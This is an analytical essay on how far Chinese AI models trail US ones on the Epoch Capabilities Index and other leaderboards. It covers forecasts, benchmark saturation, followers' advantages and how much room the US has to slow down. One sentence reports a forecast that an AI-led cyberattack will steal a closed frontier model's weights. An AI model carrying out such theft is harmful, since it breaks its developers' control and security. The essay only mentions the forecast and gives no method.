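The lag alone is a poor guide to how fast AI is improving. If US and Chinese models improve at the same rate, the Chinese ones stay seven months behind whether that rate is fast or slow. In July 2026, scaling01 projected that Chinese models would pass US ones on the Artificial Analysis index in late 2027, but never on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The US record on the ECI has since jumped above its trend. At their past rates of improvement, Chinese models would need 6 to 15 months to match that record.

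### A constant lag at any speed

If US models improve at a steady rate and Chinese models follow the same path later, the gap in points equals the US rate of gain multiplied by the lag. According to Epoch AI, the US record has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, and the lag has averaged seven months since 2023. The gap is then 14 × 7/12, or about 8 points. At 15 points a year, it would be almost 9.

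Now suppose the US doubles its rate to 28 points a year and China stays at 14.

| Months after the US speeds up | Gap | Backward-looking lag |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 points | 7 months |
| 7 | 16 points | 7 months |
| 12 | 22 points | 9.5 months |
| 24 | 36 points | 15.5 months |

The lag doesn't move for the first seven months, because Chinese models are still passing levels that US models reached at the old rate. After that it grows by half a month every month. In general, the lag grows each month by

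1 − c/u

Here c is China's present rate and u is the rate at which US models passed the level that Chinese models are passing now. If China also doubles its rate after seven months, c equals u again. The gap then settles at 16 points and the lag stays at seven months. For the first seven months, nobody could tell from the scores whether China would keep up.

Claude Fable 5.2 may have started a period of faster US progress in November. It scored 174, which is 11.5 points above Epoch's score for Claude Fable 5, released five months earlier. That is a rate of about 27 points a year. However, one model is weak evidence of a lasting change, and the two scores come from different editions of Epoch's data. If the pace of US progress has doubled, the lag won't reflect it until Chinese models pass Fable 5.

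### Is the frontier slowing down?

Chinese models might be converging on US ones because US progress is slowing. If the US rate fell by half and China's didn't, the gap in points would close in 14 months. If China's rate also fell by half when it reached the same obstacles, the gap would shrink from 8 points to 4, but the lag would stay at seven months. A narrower gap with an unchanged lag would therefore be a sign that frontier progress is slowing.

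Recent commentary in *Stanford AI100 report* (Constantin, 2026) supports this reading. It describes a Stanford study that found that scaling, which means improving models by training them with more data and computing power, was reaching its limits.

Scores on Epoch's index show AI progress speeding up. Epoch AI found that the best score grew almost twice as fast in the two years to December 2025 as in the two years before, with a 90% acceleration in April 2024. METR's time horizons also began growing 40% faster in October 2024. The US record on Epoch's index rose by 12.6 points a year between OpenAI's o1 in December 2024 and GPT-5.2 Pro in December 2025, then by 15 points a year up to Fable 5 in June 2026.

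Both findings could be right, because larger training runs are only one source of progress. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* estimated, with very wide uncertainty, that no leading company had done a training run substantially larger than GPT-4.5's, a model released in February 2025. The ECI record still kept rising. Epoch notes that the acceleration roughly coincided with reasoning models and more reinforcement learning. Models without reasoning improved by only 6 points a year.

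The Stanford AI Index, often cited for near-parity between the two countries, also shows that AI is still improving. According to Caixin Global (2026), it reported that AI coding performance rose from 60% of the human baseline to nearly 100% in one year.

### Is following easier than leading?

Chinese labs need less computing power to match a level that another lab has already reached, which could explain why the lag has stayed fairly steady. If Chinese models gained 1.7 points a year for every point they were behind, they would gain about 14 a year when 8 points behind. US models gain at the same rate, so the gap would stay the same. If the US doubled its rate, the gap would widen to 16 points, where Chinese models would also gain about 28 a year, and the lag would settle at seven months again. Chinese models would never overtake US ones this way, because their gains would shrink toward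 zero as they got close.

If this reading is right, Chinese models should improve faster when they are far behind and slower when they are close. The table uses Epoch's scores to show where five record-setting Chinese models stood when they were released. It counts the lag from the first US model that scored higher, which makes it look slightly too short.

| Date | Chinese record | US record | Gap | Lag |
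|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 May 2024 | DeepSeek V2: 124.6 | 127.6 | 3.0 points | 13.8 months |
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek R1: 139.7 | 142.7 | 3.0 points | 1.1 months |
| 1 December 2025 | DeepSeek V3.2: 146.5 | 153.1 | 6.6 points | 7.5 months |
| 27 January 2026 | Kimi K2.5: 148.2 | 155.1 | 6.9 points | 5.7 months |
| 16 July 2026 | Kimi K3: 157.3 | 162.5 | 5.2 points | 4.4 months |

DeepSeek V2 and R1 were each 3 points behind the US record. US models had taken more than a year to gain the last 3 points before V2, but only weeks or months to gain the last 3 before R1.

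Chinese models seem to improve faster when they are further behind. They gained 21 points a year between V2 and R1, starting from almost 14 months behind. After R1 nearly caught up, they gained only 8 points a year until K2.5, while US models gained 12. Then, starting from about six months behind, they gained almost 20 points a year until K3. If this last period ends with Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max in May instead of K3, the rate is still 17 points a year.

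Three periods are too few to establish a rule, and other causes could produce the same pattern. For example, R1 was an early reasoning model, so its jump may reflect a new technique more than the ease of catching up. Unsolved problems would provide better evidence, because no lab has a solution for others to follow. In July, scaling01 asked why Chinese models hadn't produced scientific breakthroughs if they were really as good as US ones. That test is fair provided that Chinese labs devote as much computing power to these problems as US labs do.

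### Are the tests running out?

Saturation also makes scores converge. *The State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026) says that benchmarks intended to challenge models for years are approaching their ceilings within months. The *AI Index Report 2026* (Stanford HAI, 2026) says the technology is advancing faster than many of the frameworks for evaluating it.

If saturation is causing the gap to close, it should close first on the oldest tests and reopen on harder ones without any change in the models. Something like this happened when Artificial Analysis changed its tests in October, though the new tests also covered different subjects. A cleaner experiment would keep the subject fixed and replace the tasks each year so that the best US model always scored about 50%. If the Chinese lag on those tasks stayed the same while scores on the old tests converged, saturation would explain the convergence.

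Saturation can't easily explain the narrowing on Epoch's index in the first half of 2026, because the index accounts for each benchmark's difficulty. But it still needs some hard benchmarks to separate the leading models. Fable 5's 90% confidence interval is 6.4 points wide, compared with 2.8 for o1. Part of the difference arises because Epoch fixes GPT-5's score at 150, which tends to give models further from 150 wider intervals. At the US pace of 14 points a year, 6.4 points is more than five months of progress, about as long as the lag itself.

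A slowing frontier is the least supported of the three interpretations. Saturation probably explains much of the apparent parity on popular tests, and the steady lag on Epoch's index is consistent with followers having an advantage.

### The July forecasts

scaling01 made these forecasts by extending the trend lines for each country and each lab. The ECI target of 161 is the estimate for Claude Mythos Preview.

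| Forecast, July 2026 | Central date | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot passes Anthropic on Artificial Analysis | February 2027 | Not given |
| China passes the US on Artificial Analysis | Late 2027 | Not given |
| Moonshot reaches 161 on the ECI | 23 December 2026 | 7 November to 22 February |
| Z.ai reaches 161 on the ECI | 31 December 2026 | 24 October to 21 April |
| China reaches 161 on the ECI | 7 March 2027 | 28 December to 18 June |
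| China passes the US on the ECI | Never | – |

These forecasts can't all be right. If Moonshot reaches 161 in December, then China also reaches it in December, not in March as the national line predicts. The national line rises more slowly partly because it starts from DeepSeek R1, which was unusually close to the US frontier for its time. The forecast ranges are also too narrow because they treat Mythos Preview's score as exact, although its 90% interval runs from 158 to 166. K3 had already almost reached the low end of that interval.

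Epoch's later scores provide a partial check on the forecasts. K3 scored 157.3, almost 2 points above the preliminary score used in the forecasts. That falls between scaling01's guess of 156 to 157 and the 158 to 159 guessed by scaling01's readers. But Fable 5's score also rose, from 160 to 162.5, so K3 ended up slightly further behind it than the forecasts assumed.

In the later data, a straight line through the 12 Chinese records from R1 to K3 rises by 10.7 points a year, compared with 13.9 for the 12 US records from o1 to Fable 5. The Chinese line reaches 161 in early March 2027, almost exactly when scaling01 predicted. But if Mythos Preview is still about a point better than Fable 5, its level on the revised scale is nearer 163.5. The Chinese line doesn't reach that level until late May, almost 14 months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

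The prediction that China will never catch up on the ECI depends heavily on the starting date of the trend. If the rates since R1 continue, the lag will grow by almost three months a year. If the rates from January to July 2026 continue, with China gaining 20 points a year and the US 16, Chinese models will draw level around the end of 2027. Neither window is obviously the right one, because the longer one includes more models but the shorter one better reflects how Chinese labs work now.

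The Artificial Analysis forecast is harder to check, because the index has changed its tests twice since July. After the latest change and the release of Fable 5.2, to meet the forecast China would have to gain 18 points more than the US in about a year. Even on the July version, a crossing might not have meant much, because the fitted curves flatten out towards 100 and two nearly saturated scores could cross with hardly any difference in ability.

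Projections from a single lab's trend can go wrong even faster. In July, scaling01 found Google already behind Chinese models on Artificial Analysis and thought Google's trend looked poor. By October, Benaich counted Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as the three labs at the frontier and reported that Google led Arena's ranking.

### How long would it take to match Fable 5.2?

Fable 5.2's score of 174 is 16.7 points above K3's. The next table shows when Chinese models would reach 174 if they kept improving from K3 at rates that Chinese or US models have sustained before.

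| Chinese rate | Where the rate comes from | Reaches 174 | Time after Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.7 points a year | Chinese records, January 2025 to July 2026 | February 2028 | 15 months |
| 14 points a year | US records since September 2024 | September 2027 | 10.5 months |
| 19.6 points a year | Chinese records, January to July 2026 | May 2027 | 6.5 months |

Only the fastest of these rates would keep the forward-looking lag below its historical average of about seven months. An ECI score for K3.1 Pro would be the first good test of whether Moonshot kept up its pace after July. At the fastest rate, a Chinese model released in late October should score about 163.

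### A prediction that came true on a narrow test

The State of AI Report, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, predicted in 2025 that a Chinese lab would overtake US labs on a major leaderboard, such as Arena or Artificial Analysis, within a year. In October 2026, State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) judged the prediction correct because Kimi K3 had reached first place on Arena's web development ranking in July.

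That grade is generous by the report's own standard. Before the grading, State of AI Report's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* said that the result should cover broad ability and survive routine leaderboard updates, adding, "A narrow subtask win does not clear the bar." K3's lead was in building web pages, a narrow task, and according to the verdict it was neither overall nor sustained. The prediction was a hit as originally worded, because it required only a major leaderboard, but it should count as a miss if treated as a forecast of the overall lag.

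None of the nine new predictions for 2027 is about China's position, but one could change it suddenly if it came true. That prediction is that an AI-led cyberattack will steal the complete weights of a closed frontier model. If a Chinese lab obtained those weights, its lag would fall to zero for that model, although it would still need enough chips to run it and the skill to build the next one.

### Would AI that does AI research widen the lag?

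AI already does some of the work of improving AI. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's measured research and development work on models in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, according to company figures cited by Benaich. Researchers still set and supervised the tasks, and Benaich says that sustained, fully autonomous self-improvement hasn't been demonstrated. AI Futures Project judged that AI's boost to research was behind the pace in *AI 2027*, its scenario of rapid automation.

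If better models speed up AI research, the US lead would grow in points but not necessarily in months. Suppose models at a given level of ability speed up research by the same amount in both countries. Chinese models would then follow the same curve as US models, seven months behind. The gap in points would still widen as progress accelerated, because a seven-month lag equals about 8 points when models improve by 14 points a year and about 33 points when they improve by 56.

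The lag in months would grow if equally good models sped up Chinese labs less than US labs. This is likely, because Chinese labs have fewer chips, and automated researchers need chips both to run and to do experiments. Suppose a given level of AI doubles the US rate of progress from 14 to 28 but raises China's only to 21. China would then progress at three quarters of the US rate at the same level of AI, and the lag would grow by three months a year.

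Access to US models can help Chinese labs narrow the lag. A Chinese lab that can use Claude or GPT for its engineering gets help from models better than its own, so it may speed up sooner than its own models would allow. If US labs kept their best research models to themselves, they would remove that advantage and make the lag harder to measure.

The State of AI Report also predicts that an autonomous AI team, setting its own agenda, will beat human-led model research given equal time and computing power. If that happens in the US first, China's rate of progress over the following year would show how much the chip shortage matters.

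### How far could the US slow down?

In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei argued that the size of the US lead over China limits how far democracies can slow AI development. Under the constant-lag model, US labs with a seven-month lead could give up seven months' progress before Chinese models drew level. They could stop for seven months, work at half speed for 14, or work at three-quarter speed for 28, but any one of these would use up the whole lead.

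The calculation assumes that China keeps progressing at the same rate. If following is easier than leading, Chinese progress would slow as the gap closed, and US labs would have more time than calculated. They would have less if Chinese labs sped up, for instance by getting more chips. The measured lead is also uncertain by several months, which is a large share of the total time available.

Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, replied in December that nobody had said how large a lead would be enough. People in Washington told her that stricter export controls and measures against distillation would make the US more comfortable with slowing down. She took the policies aimed at slowing Chinese AI to imply that the answer was "the larger, the better".

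Qian thinks the worry is partly psychological. People suspect that China has some advantage that benchmarks miss and will soon speed up its progress. She examines several possible advantages and finds them weak. China generates about twice as much electricity as the US, but industry uses almost two thirds of it, and electricity can't replace missing chips. China has many talented researchers, but of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at US institutions in 2019, 87 were still at US institutions in 2025. Chinese data is also less of an advantage than it seems, because labs in both countries pre-train largely on the same, mostly Western, internet.

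If she is right, China is unlikely to accelerate suddenly during a US slowdown of a few months. Her evidence is weaker for a slowdown of several years, because China could build more chip factories in that time.

Qian's objection is stronger against those who want to widen the lead first than against Amodei's formula, which doesn't need a threshold because even a small lead allows a small slowdown. But Amodei also wants democracies to keep their lead "as large as possible", and without a target, any lead can seem too small to justify slowing down. Qian warns that "get ahead first" could become a permanent argument against regulating the speed of development.

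One way Qian lists to widen the lead is to speed up US AI progress, including through AI that improves itself. The US would speed up now so that it could slow down later. Under the constant-lag model, this would immediately widen the gap in points, but it would lengthen the US lead in months only if Chinese labs couldn't follow at the same speed.
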